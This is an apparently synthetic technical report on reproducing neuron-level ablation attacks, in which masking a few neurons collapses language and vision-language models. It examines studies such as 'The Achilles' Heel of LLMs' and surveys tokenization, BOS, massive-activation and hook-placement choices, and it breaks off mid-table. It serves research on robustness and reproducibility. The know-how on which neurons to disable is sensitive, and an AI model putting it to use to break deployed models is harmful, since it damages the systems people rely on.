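# Reproducibility of neuron-level attack experiments across hardware and software, and what a standard protocol must fix

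## What a neuron-level attack experiment measures

A neuron-level attack experiment tests how far a trained neural network depends on a small number of its internal units, called neurons. The experimenter switches off a few neurons while the network runs, measures its performance, then switches off a few more and measures again. Plotting performance against the number of neurons switched off gives a degradation curve. Since late 2025, at least three research groups have published such results for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and for related models that also take in images. All three found that switching off a very small share of a model's neurons can turn its answers into nonsense.

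The method comes from neurology, where researchers learn what a region of the brain does by studying patients who have lost it. In neural networks it serves two purposes. It helps to explain how a model works inside, and it gives an idea of how little an attacker would have to change to break one. (Some related studies look for neurons tied to a model's refusal of harmful requests. The experiments described here concern the loss of ordinary abilities, such as continuing a sentence.)

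Both purposes depend on the experiment's numbers. If a second laboratory repeats the experiment on its own machines and gets a different curve, either the first result was wrong or the two laboratories made some small choice differently, perhaps the model of graphics processor. To tell which, the second laboratory needs to know exactly what the experiment measures.

### The network, its neurons and the damage

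A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), combines the entries using weights set during training, and passes a new vector on. The language models discussed here are transformers, which have dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

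A neuron is one numbered entry of a vector that a layer computes. It takes a new value for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model processes. Each layer computes several vectors, including its final output, and authors choose different ones, so "neuron 400 in layer 2" is ambiguous unless the author also names the vector.

Masking a neuron, also called ablation, means setting its value to zero (or to another fixed value) each time the network computes it. The stored weights don't change, so the model returns to its original behavior when the experimenter removes the mask. Masking requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights and internal values. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but someone using a company's chatbot does not.

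The usual measure of damage is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where P(x_t | x_{<t}) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Higher is worse. Because of the exponential, a few very bad predictions can raise the figure a long way, and authors often work with its logarithm.

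The Llama 3 models choose among roughly 128,000 possible tokens, so one that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of roughly 128,000. Some of the masked models below have much higher perplexities, which means they assign nearly all their probability to wrong tokens.

Perplexity can also understate how much an attack reduces a model's usefulness. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) masked 126 neurons in the model Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy fell to zero on all four of their benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and arithmetic in several languages. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose only from 15.69 to 23.74.

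### Ranking first, then masking

The ideal experiment would find the smallest set of neurons whose loss breaks the model. Nobody can run this experiment because each set would need its own test, and a model with a million neurons has more than 10^17 possible sets of three.

Experimenters therefore work in two stages. In the ranking stage, they run the model on some inputs, called calibration data, and give every neuron a score meant to predict its importance. One common score is the size of the neuron's value, and another is how much that value changes with the input. They then sort the neurons by score into a single list, from most to least important.

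In the masking stage, researchers mask the first neuron on the list and measure performance, then do the same with the first two, then the first three, and so on. For a more robust model, they may add neurons a hundred at a time. They stop when performance crosses a failure threshold chosen in advance. The number of neurons masked at that point is the collapse point, k*.

This procedure finds a set of neurons whose masking is sufficient to break the model. It does not show that no smaller set exists, because a smaller one could be scattered down the ranked list, where the search never tests it alone. The curve depends on the ranking as well as the model, so another ranking of the same model can give a very different curve. As a control, the experimenter masks the same number of neurons chosen at random. If performance barely drops, the damage in the original experiment came from which neurons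 were masked rather than how many.

### Two studies

The rest of this report uses two studies as examples. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, first posted in October 2025, Qin, Lyu and colleagues tested 21 language models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights (0.5B to 72B). To rank the neurons, they gave each model one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then 100 versions of the same passage with random noise added to the input vectors. They put the neurons whose values changed most at the top of the list, then masked neurons one at a time from the top until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

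Masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the largest model, raised its perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 10.23 to about 22,400. The model also scored zero on seven benchmarks of skills such as knowledge, reasoning and programming, as did two other models of about the same size. Most of the models failed after a few neurons were masked, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed only at 45. Masking random neurons in three of the largest models raised perplexity gradually.

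In this study, the perplexity of Gemma-7B rose by 20 orders of magnitude, from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10^21. This is the study's best-known figure, but the abstract wrongly attributes the increase of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" to the 72B model, which is about ten times larger. That model's perplexity increased by a factor of about 2,200, a little over three orders of magnitude. A laboratory that tried to reproduce the abstract's claim would be looking for a result the study never obtained for that model.

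In *Minimal neuron ablation triggers catastrophic collapse in the language core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) tested two 7B vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which answer questions about pictures. They gave the models photographs from ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups, always with the same request to describe the object. They ranked neurons by the size of their values and, for InstructBLIP only, also by how strongly the model's error responded to them.

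They count a model as collapsed when its perplexity rises at least tenfold in a single masking step and its CLIP score, which measures how well a text fits a picture, falls to 22 or lower from a normal level of about 30. LLaVA met both conditions after they masked five neurons, or four when they masked a different vector in the feed-forward part. The number was the same for all ten categories. The collapsed model produced empty answers or strings of repeated characters.

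InstructBLIP was much more robust. Making it collapse took between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, counted in steps of 100, depending on the category and the vector. Cars and tables were at the low end and trains at the high end. With the same machine, model and method, changing the kind of photograph moved the collapse point more than tenfold. Before attributing a difference between two laboratories to hardware, researchers need to rule out other causes with effects this large.

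Whether the damage looks gradual or sudden also depends on the measure. As Lu and colleagues masked the first four neurons in LLaVA, using the car photographs, the CLIP score fell gradually from 31 to 21 while perplexity barely changed. Perplexity then rose sharply when they masked the fifth.

The two groups worked under these conditions:

| | Qin and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
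| Processor | Four Nvidia A800s | One Nvidia H100 |
| Number format | FP16 | FP32 |
| Calibration data | One 30-token text | 300 images in each of 10 categories |
| Seed | 42 | None stated |
| Code | Linked from the paper | None linked |

FP16 and FP32 are formats that store each number in 16 or 32 bits; fewer bits mean larger rounding errors. A seed is the starting value of a random number generator, and fixing it makes the generator repeat the same draws. This is useful in the first study because the ranking depends on random noise. The second study adds no noise, but repeating it still requires the same images.

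The two groups differ in every row. They also tested different models, used different rankings and scored different texts. The gap between 3 neurons in one study and 1,000 in the other is therefore not evidence about how the A800 and the H100 differ. Each group ran all its experiments on one type of processor, so neither can show how a different processor would have changed its curve.

### Three grades of reproduction

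"We reproduced the result" can mean three things, and they differ a great deal in how much they demand.

- **Identical bits.** Every number in the rerun equals the original down to the last binary digit. A computer can check this by comparing files.
- **The same curve within a tolerance.** For each number of masked neurons, the two performance figures agree to within a stated margin, say 5%.
- **The same conclusion.** The claim in words still holds, for example that fewer than ten neurons are enough to collapse the model.

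Requiring bit-identical results helps find errors, because any difference proves that something changed, but most scientific purposes don't need that much agreement. For example, Qin and colleagues measured the perplexity of the unmasked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as 17.9204 in FP16 and 17.9218 in FP32. These results fail a bit-for-bit comparison but would pass under any reasonable tolerance.

The harder problem lies between the curve and the conclusion, and it comes from the shape of the curve. The same small model collapses at four neurons, which the authors number 0 to 3. They masked every possible combination of the four. Taken in numerical order, the perplexities run as follows:

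| Neurons masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 17.9 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 1,590,000 |

No combination of three took perplexity above 25. The whole collapse happens in one step.

A slight change in the scores could move a harmless neuron into fourth place in a rerun and push the last of the original four down to fifth. With four neurons masked, perplexity would then be about 25 in the rerun and 1.59 million in the original, a more than 60,000-fold difference. With five masked, the two curves would meet again. The rerun would fail any sensible tolerance on perplexity, even though the collapse point would have moved only from four neurons to five and the conclusion that a handful of neurons can break the model would still hold.

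The study's own results contain a milder discrepancy. Its tables report two unmasked perplexities for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on WikiText-103, 10.23 and 6.48. These baselines differ by more than a third, so they fail a 5% tolerance before any neurons are masked. Masking three neurons makes the model collapse in both measurements, raising perplexity to about 22,400 and 22,315.

Across laboratories the gap is wider still. Ji and colleagues tested two of the same models with a different ranking method and a different collection of Wikipedia text:

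| Model | Masked by Qin and colleagues | Perplexity | Masked by Ji and colleagues | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.9 → 1,590,000 | 42 | 17.8 → 807 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 9.75 → 96,400 | 1,077 | 12.6 → 561 |

Both groups conclude that the model depends on a tiny set of neurons, and agreement between such different methods is good evidence for that general claim, but not for the specific figure of four neurons in the Llama model. The shares of neurons they report are also hard to compare, because the groups must be counting different things. Their published shares for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that the model has about 233 million neurons in one study and about 1.3 million in the other.

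On a shallow curve the problem is reversed, because a small change in perplexity can shift the collapse point by many neurons. Masking 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 7.40 to 101, about fourteenfold, which is not far above the tenfold rise that defined collapse. With the threshold set at a hundredfold rise instead, the search passed 1,000 neurons without reaching it. If a rerun of a model like this gave slightly lower perplexities, its curve could nearly match the original but miss the tenfold threshold at 45 neurons and not cross it until perhaps hundreds of neurons later. The rerun would be within a tolerance on perplexity, but its reported collapse point would be far from the original.

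## Preparing the inputs and configuring the model

Before an experimenter scores any neurons, software converts the text or image into numbers and loads the model. Both steps use a long list of settings, many of them left at their defaults. Each setting can change the unmasked performance, the ranking of the neurons, or both. For a neuron-level attack, the most important may be which token comes first in the input.

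### From text to tokens

A tokenizer splits a text into tokens and replaces each with a number, which the model uses to look up a starting vector. Developers sometimes revise a tokenizer after releasing its model, and the library that runs the tokenizer also changes. A different split gives the model different vectors. It also changes perplexity directly, because the formula divides by the number of tokens. If a model gives a text the same total probability but the tokenizer cuts it into 10% more tokens, a perplexity of 10 becomes about 8.1.

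Some tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which stands for no word, in front of every text. The Llama and Mistral models use one, while others such as Qwen and Pythia do not (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Position Zero Special?*). An option in the code can usually turn it on or off.

Developers train chat models on text wrapped in a chat template, which adds markers around each turn, the speaker's name and sometimes default instructions or the current date. A researcher may use the template when running a benchmark but not when measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the opening tokens can differ within one study.

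Templates often include the BOS token. If the code then tokenizes the finished text with default settings, the input starts with two BOS tokens. Peng and colleagues measured the effect of repeating the token on 1,024 web passages of up to 64 tokens. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B was about 25 with one BOS token, 26 with two and 50 with eight.

Truncation cuts any text longer than a set maximum. Very short inputs can change the ranking. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues found between 10 and 39 critical neurons for inputs they listed as under ten tokens, and always 7 for longer ones. But they appear to have counted words rather than tokens. One text listed as three tokens, "Archivist, Memory, Eternity", also has two commas, and the Llama tokenizer makes each comma a separate token. A laboratory that applied the ten-token minimum using that tokenizer would allow shorter texts than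 those in their longer group.

To process several texts at once, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. It then passes the model an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that separates real tokens from padding. Models that generate text usually have the padding on the left, according to *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025). *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) explains that padding in front of a token can change the token's position number even when the padding vectors are all zeros. The code must therefore preserve the original numbering.

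*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) describes several common mistakes in handling padding. If a programmer leaves out the attention mask in the widely used Transformers library, the model treats padding as real input. Padding on the right, or reusing the end-of-text token as padding, can corrupt generated text without warning. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, even a few padding tokens changed the models' internal values. In attack experiments, code that averages a neuron's value over all positions also includes padding in the average unless it removes the padding first.

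Long texts must be split into windows before the model can score them. The simplest method is to cut the text into separate blocks. The first tokens of each block then have almost no context, so shorter blocks give higher perplexity. For example, a text of 4,096 tokens loses context at the start of two blocks if each block has 2,048 tokens, and at the start of 64 blocks if each has 64. If the code tokenizes the whole text before cutting it, only the first block begins with BOS. Another method is to overlap the windows and score only the last part of each.

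Qin and colleagues report two baseline perplexities for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 10.23 and 6.48. A wrong setting in one run or a slip in the table seems more likely than a general change of method, such as a different choice of windows or texts, because five other models also have two baselines in their tables and each pair differs by less than 3%. The higher figure is the odd one, since it puts the 72B model's perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages, only 0.49 above its perplexity on WikiText-103. The gap is at least 3 points for all six smaller Qwen2.5 models.

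### The first token and massive activations

In many language models, a few internal values are thousands of times larger than the rest, and they tend to occur on the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations appeared only in entries 1415 and 2533 of the output vector, and only on the first token and the first period or line break.

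A ranking by size would put those two neurons at or near the top, and masking them would do great damage. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in a single layer to zero, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also did no harm, which suggests that they act as constants in the model.

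There is some evidence that attack studies are finding these same neurons. The language part of LLaVA-1.5 is a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), a later version of the study described above, found that all of LLaVA-1.5's critical neurons were in layers 1 and 30, counting from zero. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B emerge and fade at about those depths. Comparing the neurons' index numbers would show whether they are the same neurons.

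Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found critical units without calibration text. They fed Llama-3-70B a BOS token, identified the five largest activations in one early feed-forward block and zeroed the weights that produced them. This raised perplexity on WikiText from 2.68 to about 11,100.

The special role of the first token comes from the way attention works. For the token at position i, an attention calculation produces

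$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j W_O$$

where v_j is a vector computed from token j, W_O is a fixed matrix and the weights α_ij add up to 1. The sum covers only the token itself and those before it. The first token has nothing before it, so its weight on itself is 1 and its output contains no mixture of other tokens.

Peng and colleagues use a simple model to show why this makes the first token stand out. Suppose that every v_j has length 1 and that any two of them have an expected dot product of a². If a token gives the others weights p_j, the expected squared length of the average is

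$$a^2+(1-a^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

For the first token, the squared weights sum to 1, so the result is 1. For a token that spreads its weight over many others, they sum to nearly zero, so the result is close to a². In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS, the measured average length was 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward parts of the early layers then amplify the difference.

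Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this explanation by forcing the sixteenth token to put all its attention weight on itself. They measured the share of attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer, that gave this token an average weight above 0.3. In Llama-3.2-3B, this share rose from almost zero to 74%, and the token developed massive activations. The effect appeared in all five models but was weaker in Mistral-7B.

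BOS also has an effect when it isn't the first token. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to the sixteenth position in Llama-3.2-3B, 43% of heads concentrated on it, while 89% concentrated on the ordinary word now in first place. Models without BOS also have massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that in Qwen3-4B these appear on whichever token comes first.

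What happens when a researcher drops BOS depends on the model. These figures come from the measurements of Peng and colleagues, with their losses converted to perplexity:

| Model | Perplexity with BOS | Without | Heads concentrating on the first token, with BOS | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3 | 16.3 | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.0 | 27.7 | 90.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 87.5% | 1.9% |

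Llama-3.1-8B's baseline gets 14% worse and Mistral-7B's gets 5% better. Even before any masking, the first change would exceed a 5% tolerance and the second would be about at its limit.

The effect can be far larger in a model trained with BOS always first. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 120 million weights. Removing BOS from one trained this way raised its perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. By the tenfold rule that Qin and colleagues use, that model collapsed even though no neurons were disabled. A model trained without BOS fixed in first position barely changed.

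In Mistral-7B, adding a BOS token also changes which token carries the massive activation. Oh and colleagues found it on the first period when the text had no BOS, and on BOS when they put one at the start. A ranking based only on values at the first position would miss it when the text has no BOS.

Averaging over positions doesn't remove the problem. A neuron whose value is 2,622 on one token and 0.2 on the other 29 has an average of about 88. If the large value is on the first token and the code discards that token, as some programs do, the average falls to 0.2 and the neuron drops far down the list.

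Newer models may be less sensitive to the BOS token. Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as designs that reduce massive activations and the concentration of attention on the first token. *BOS Summary* (2026) leaves the BOS token in place but alters the attention mask so that its position carries information about the prompt. In every model tested, later layers then attend less to BOS and more to other prompt tokens. Results from a 2024 model are a poor guide to how much BOS matters in a model with a different attention design.

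### One sentence, three openings

Suppose a laboratory gives Llama-3.2-1B the sentence "The cat sat." It could reach the model in any of these forms (the template here is simplified):

| Position | With BOS | Without BOS | In a chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | The | BOS |
| 1 | The | cat | Marker that opens a heading |
| 2 | cat | sat | Name of the speaker |
| 3 | sat | . | Marker that closes the heading |
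| 4 | . | | Line breaks |
| 5 | | | The |

With BOS, position 0 holds the same vector for every text, because its starting vector is fixed and nothing comes before it. If the text starts with "The", attention in the first layer mixes the vector for "The" with the one for BOS. Without BOS, "The" is at position 0 and attends only to itself, and a text that started with a different word would have a different vector there.

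Attention patterns with and without BOS differ sharply in the first two layers of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16, and then converge. The averages that Peng and colleagues published imply that about 64% of heads in the first layer concentrate on position 0 with BOS and practically none do without it, while in the second layer nearly 100% do with BOS and practically none without it. By the third layer, the model has amplified whichever token is in first place, and from there on the averages are 91.5% with BOS and 90.9% without it.

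A ranking for this model should therefore change most in the first two layers. This is a problem for attack experiments, which often find critical neurons near the beginning of a network. From the third layer on, the same neurons probably have the largest values either way.

The template keeps BOS first but puts four more tokens before "The", and attention mixes them into every word of the sentence. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, where the first period or line break also carries massive activations, those activations would probably move from the sentence's period to the template's line break. None of the studies described here plotted degradation curves for the same model with and without BOS, so nobody yet knows by how many neurons the collapse point would shift.

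### From picture to numbers

A vision-language model takes in a picture as three color values for each pixel, which software first decodes from the image file. Different decoders for compressed formats such as JPEG can give slightly different pixel values from the same file, and some libraries list the colors as blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue.

Resizing can make a larger difference. Suppose a row of pixels repeats the brightness values 255, 0, 0, 255 and the software shrinks it to a quarter of its width. A method that blends only the two pixels nearest the center of each group gives 0, which is black. A method that averages the whole group gives 127.5, a medium gray. Libraries may call both methods "bilinear", because some versions of bilinear resizing smooth the picture first and others do not.

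Cropping determines how much of the picture the model receives. LLaVA-1.5 takes 336 × 336 pixel images. If the software shrinks a 500 × 375 photograph until its shorter side is 336 pixels, the result is 448 × 336, and cropping that to a central square removes a quarter of the picture. Padding the photograph to a square with blank bands keeps the whole picture but leaves a quarter of the input blank.

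Finally, the software normalizes each color by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. The red value of a white pixel becomes 1.93 with the constants used for CLIP, a widely used image model, and 2.25 with the equally common ImageNet constants.

These choices probably matter little for the collapse point of LLaVA. Lu and colleagues found the same critical neurons for all ten categories of photograph, and the collapsed model also failed on plain text. InstructBLIP is more sensitive to them, since its collapse point varied widely between categories.

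The CLIP score is another weak point, because a second model has to process the same picture. For photographs of oranges, InstructBLIP's score at collapse was 21.70, just under the limit of 22. If different resizing raised it by 0.4, that step would no longer count as a collapse. The search might then continue for a long time, because the required jump in perplexity would already have happened. The paper's set-up description gives the image collection, the number of pictures and the prompt, but not the resizing method.

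### Configuring the model

**Checkpoint revision.** A model's owner can replace the files on a download site without changing the model's name, so an experiment's record must include the exact revision. Related versions of a model can also behave differently under attack. Qin and colleagues masked the same seven neurons in three 70B Llama models. All three collapsed, but perplexity reached 33.3 million in Llama 3, 21.4 million in Llama 3.1 and 3.9 million in Llama 3.3.

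**Evaluation mode.** Some models use dropout during training, which sets a random share of values to zero and scales up the others to compensate. Evaluation mode turns dropout off. If a researcher forgets to set it, dropout masks random neurons on every run, in addition to those the experiment masks. Models without dropout are unaffected. Oh and colleagues cite Phi-3's use of dropout as a difference from the Llama family.

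**Number format.** FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. BF16, another 16-bit format, covers a far larger range but with fewer significant digits. Sun and colleagues found massive activations above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. The model's normalization steps square these values, and the results exceed the FP16 limit unless the software switches to a wider format.

Qin and colleagues ran three small models in FP16, FP32 and the 64-bit format FP64, and the perplexities after masking agreed to three digits. This is good evidence that rounding doesn't cause the collapse. However, they masked the same list of neurons each time, so the test doesn't show whether ranking the neurons in another format would produce the same list.

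Quantization saves memory by replacing each weight, and sometimes each activation, with the nearest of a small number of levels. A massive activation can force these levels so far apart that smaller values are lost. If 127 steps must cover the range from zero to 2,622, each step is about 20.6, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes zero. Most methods handle the largest values separately for this reason, so the record should name the method as well as the number of bits. Oh and colleagues ran their 405B model in 8-bit form to fit it in their processors' memory, so any comparison with their smaller models mixes the effect of size with the effect of quantization.

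Libraries offer several routines that compute the same attention formula but add the terms in different orders, which changes the rounding. Some routines never store the attention weights, so a researcher who wants to read them may have to switch to another routine.

When a model generates text, it first processes the whole prompt and stores some of the results in the key-value cache. It then processes only one new token at a time. If the experimenter starts masking after the first pass, the cache still holds results from the intact model, including those for the first token, so the attack will look weaker than it is.

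The cache also affects how neurons are ranked. Lu and colleagues recorded each neuron's value "after generating the first token", which could mean during the pass over the whole prompt or during the next pass. With a cache, the next pass processes only the new token, so the two passes would give different scores for any neuron with a massive activation on the prompt's first token.

**Decoding settings.** Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws one at random, and a temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens appear. Qin and colleagues used greedy decoding for their benchmarks and allowed 50 or 512 new tokens, depending on the task. Decoding settings don't affect perplexity on a fixed text, but they do affect the degradation curves of Lu and colleagues, who calculated perplexity on text that the model generated.

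The weights of a 72B model take up about 144 gigabytes in FP16. Qin and colleagues used A800 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so they must have split the largest model across processors or moved part of it into ordinary memory. The smallest models would have fit on one processor. Software can split a model by placing whole layers on different processors and copying values between them, or by dividing a single matrix calculation between processors and adding up the partial results.

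Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had trouble with both number format and splitting when they reran another group's experiments on four Nvidia A6000 processors for *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on how to compare success rates in safety testing. FP16 was unstable, so they switched to BF16. They then allowed only the most probable token at each step, which should give the same text every time, but the output sometimes varied.

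They repeated the test using only standard library calls, and the variation remained, which makes a bug in their own code unlikely. They suggest automatic splitting and BF16 as possible causes but did not test either alone. The automatic option they used places whole layers on each processor, which doesn't by itself change the order of any sum, so splitting may not be the cause. Running a smaller model on a single processor would have helped to separate the two.

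### Fields to record

The best record of an input is the input itself. A laboratory can save the final token numbers and, for pictures, the final pixel values. Anyone repeating the experiment can then compare files before running the model. The settings still need recording, because they show where a difference came from:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Exact revision and library version |
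| Opening tokens | Number of BOS tokens; whether rankings and averages include them |
| Chat template | Full text after filling in, including any date |
| Length | Maximum number of tokens and which end the software cuts |
| Padding | Side, token, attention mask and position numbering |
| Perplexity windows | Length, overlap, BOS in each window, joined or separate documents, which tokens count |
| Pictures | Decoder, color order, resizing method and smoothing, cropping or blank bands, normalization constants |
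| Weights | Exact revision |
| Mode | Evaluation or training; dropout rate |
| Numbers | Format used for ranking and for masking; quantization method and bits |
| Attention | Name of the routine |
| Cache | On or off; whether masking covers the first pass over the prompt |
| Decoding | Greedy or sampling, temperature, maximum new tokens |
| Processors | Which layers or parts of layers ran on each one |

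## Where the hook is placed and what it masks

To mask a neuron, the experimenter attaches a hook to the model. A hook is a function that runs whenever the calculation reaches a chosen point, and it can read or change the values there. Moving the hook from one side of a matrix to the other changes what counts as a neuron and how many neurons the model has.

### What masking removes

In most current language models, the feed-forward part of a layer has a gate. It takes in a vector x and computes

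$$y=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The three Ws are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU turns each entry z into z/(1 + e^(−z)). In the language part of LLaVA-1.5, x and y have 4,096 entries each. The gate (W_gate) and the up-projection (W_up) each expand x to 11,008 entries, and the down-projection (W_down) shrinks the result back to 4,096.

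If h stands for the vector that W_down multiplies, each entry of the output is a sum over the entries of h:

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{11008}W_{\text{down}}[i,j]\,h_j$$

If a hook sets entry j of the gate's output to zero, h_j also becomes zero because SiLU(0) = 0, and column j of W_down no longer contributes to y. That column holds 4,096 weights, and removing its contribution can change every entry of y. Zeroing entry j of the up-projection's output, or h_j itself, has the same effect.

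If the hook sets y_i to zero instead, this has the same effect as zeroing row i of W_down, which holds 11,008 weights. No other entry of y changes.

Zeroing an entry of h can change the output y differently from zeroing the same entry of y. Suppose h is (3, −1, 2) and W_down has the rows (1, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 1), so that y = W_down h is (1, 14). Zeroing the first entry of h changes y to (−2, 2), while zeroing the first entry of y changes it to (0, 14).

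The layer then adds y to the residual stream, a running vector that carries information from each layer to the next. Zeroing y_i stops this layer from adding to coordinate i, but earlier layers' contributions remain and later layers can still add to them. Zeroing coordinate i of the residual stream is a stronger intervention because it erases everything added there so far. Sun and colleagues intervened on the residual stream when they zeroed massive activations in a layer's output.

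Other studies use different units. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies image models without a gate and defines a neuron as an entry of the first feed-forward matrix's output. Masking one removes a column of the second matrix, as with a gate neuron. In the attention parts of object-detection models, *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) sets randomly chosen blocks of 32 weights to zero instead of masking neurons, so each step removes only part of a row or column.

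### Gate neurons and down-projection neurons

Lu and colleagues ranked and masked neurons at the gate's output and at the down-projection's output. LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after they masked five gate neurons (three in layer 1 and two in layer 30) or four down-projection neurons (two in each of those layers).

The four critical down-projection neurons are split evenly between two layers, which is further evidence that they carry the massive activations of the underlying model, LLaMA2-7B. Those activations occupy just two entries of the residual stream. Down-projection neurons have the same numbering as the residual stream, so the four neurons may be the same two entries, counted once in the layer where the model writes the large values and again in the layer where it cancels them.

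This would also explain why the two positions need such similar numbers. Row i and column j of W_down share a single weight, so if one very large product W_down[i,j]h_j creates a massive activation, masking either input neuron j or output neuron i removes it. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work on "super weights", single weights in this matrix whose removal badly damages a model.

For InstructBLIP, the down-projection needed fewer neurons in eight of the ten categories of photograph. Trains and oranges went the other way. The shares below assume 32 layers, each with 11,008 gate neurons and 4,096 down-projection neurons:

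| Category | Gate neurons at collapse | Share of all gate neurons | Down-projection neurons at collapse | Share of all down-projection neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,200 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Pencil box | 2,000 | 0.6% | 1,300 | 1.0% |
| Dog | 3,100 | 0.9% | 2,400 | 1.8% |
| Orange | 1,900 | 0.5% | 2,800 | 2.1% |
| Train | 10,600 | 3.0% | 14,400 | 11.0% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the down-projection is more vulnerable than the gate. This is usually true when vulnerability is measured by the number of neurons masked, although for cats, cars and apples the gap is only two search steps of 100 neurons each. When it is measured by the share of available neurons masked, the gate is more vulnerable in all ten categories and in LLaVA. The same is true when it is measured by the number of W_down weights removed. For cars, masking at the gate removes about 4.9 million of these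 weights, and masking at the down-projection removes about 11 million.

It is also unclear which LLaVA result belongs to which position. In the results table, masking at the gate leaves only end-of-text tokens, but in their discussion Lu and colleagues attribute the empty answers to masking at the down-projection and say that masking at the gate produces repeated characters. Anyone repeating the experiment should save the outputs as well as the scores.

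Qin and colleagues obtained a very different result for gate and up-projection neurons in three small models. The last column gives the perplexity after they masked the three or four neurons that their main search had found:

| Model | Unmasked | Top 10 gate and up neurons | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Main search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.2 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.1 | 1,730,000 |
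| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 307 | 1,590,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 498 | 387,000 |

The study describes the gate and up-projection damage as mild, and it is far smaller than in the last column. But by the study's own tenfold rule, both Llama models had collapsed by 1,000 neurons. The table gives each model a single row for both positions, so it is unclear which position each figure describes. A later table, labeled as random masking at the gate, repeats the same numbers, so the study has no separate random control for the gate.

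In the random control for the up-projection, masking 1,000 random neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave an average perplexity of 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. A standard deviation larger than the average means that a few trials accounted for most of the increase in perplexity, probably because they happened to mask an important neuron.

Masking five gate neurons broke LLaVA, while masking 1,000 gate and up-projection neurons left Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a perplexity of 43. The two studies used different models and texts, and one ranked neurons by the size of their values while the other ranked them by their response to noise. These differences may explain the gap.

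The hook's position can make either ranking misleading. A gate value of 10 stays almost exactly 10 after SiLU, but a value of −10 becomes −0.0005. The two neurons tie in a ranking by size, although masking the second does almost nothing. Noise can also move a strongly negative gate value a long way while barely changing h. A list that combines gate and up-projection neurons can also include the same entry of h twice. Scoring neurons by h_j times the length of column j of W_down would avoid these problems, because that product is the size of the contribution that the mask removes.

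To find out which explanation is right, a laboratory could run both rankings at both positions in one model, using one text.

### How many neurons a model has

A hook on the down-projection can read its input, h, or its output, y. In Qwen2.5-72B, h has 29,568 entries and y has 8,192. Qin and colleagues describe their critical units as neurons in the "MLP down_proj components", which could mean either vector, and they do not state which they masked.

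Their published shares point to outputs. Dividing the number of critical neurons by the share gives the total that they counted. The table compares this total with the number of values that enter or leave the modules in the attention and feed-forward parts, including the SiLU step and the feed-forward part as a whole:

| Model | Implied total | Module outputs | Total ÷ outputs | Module inputs | Total ÷ inputs |
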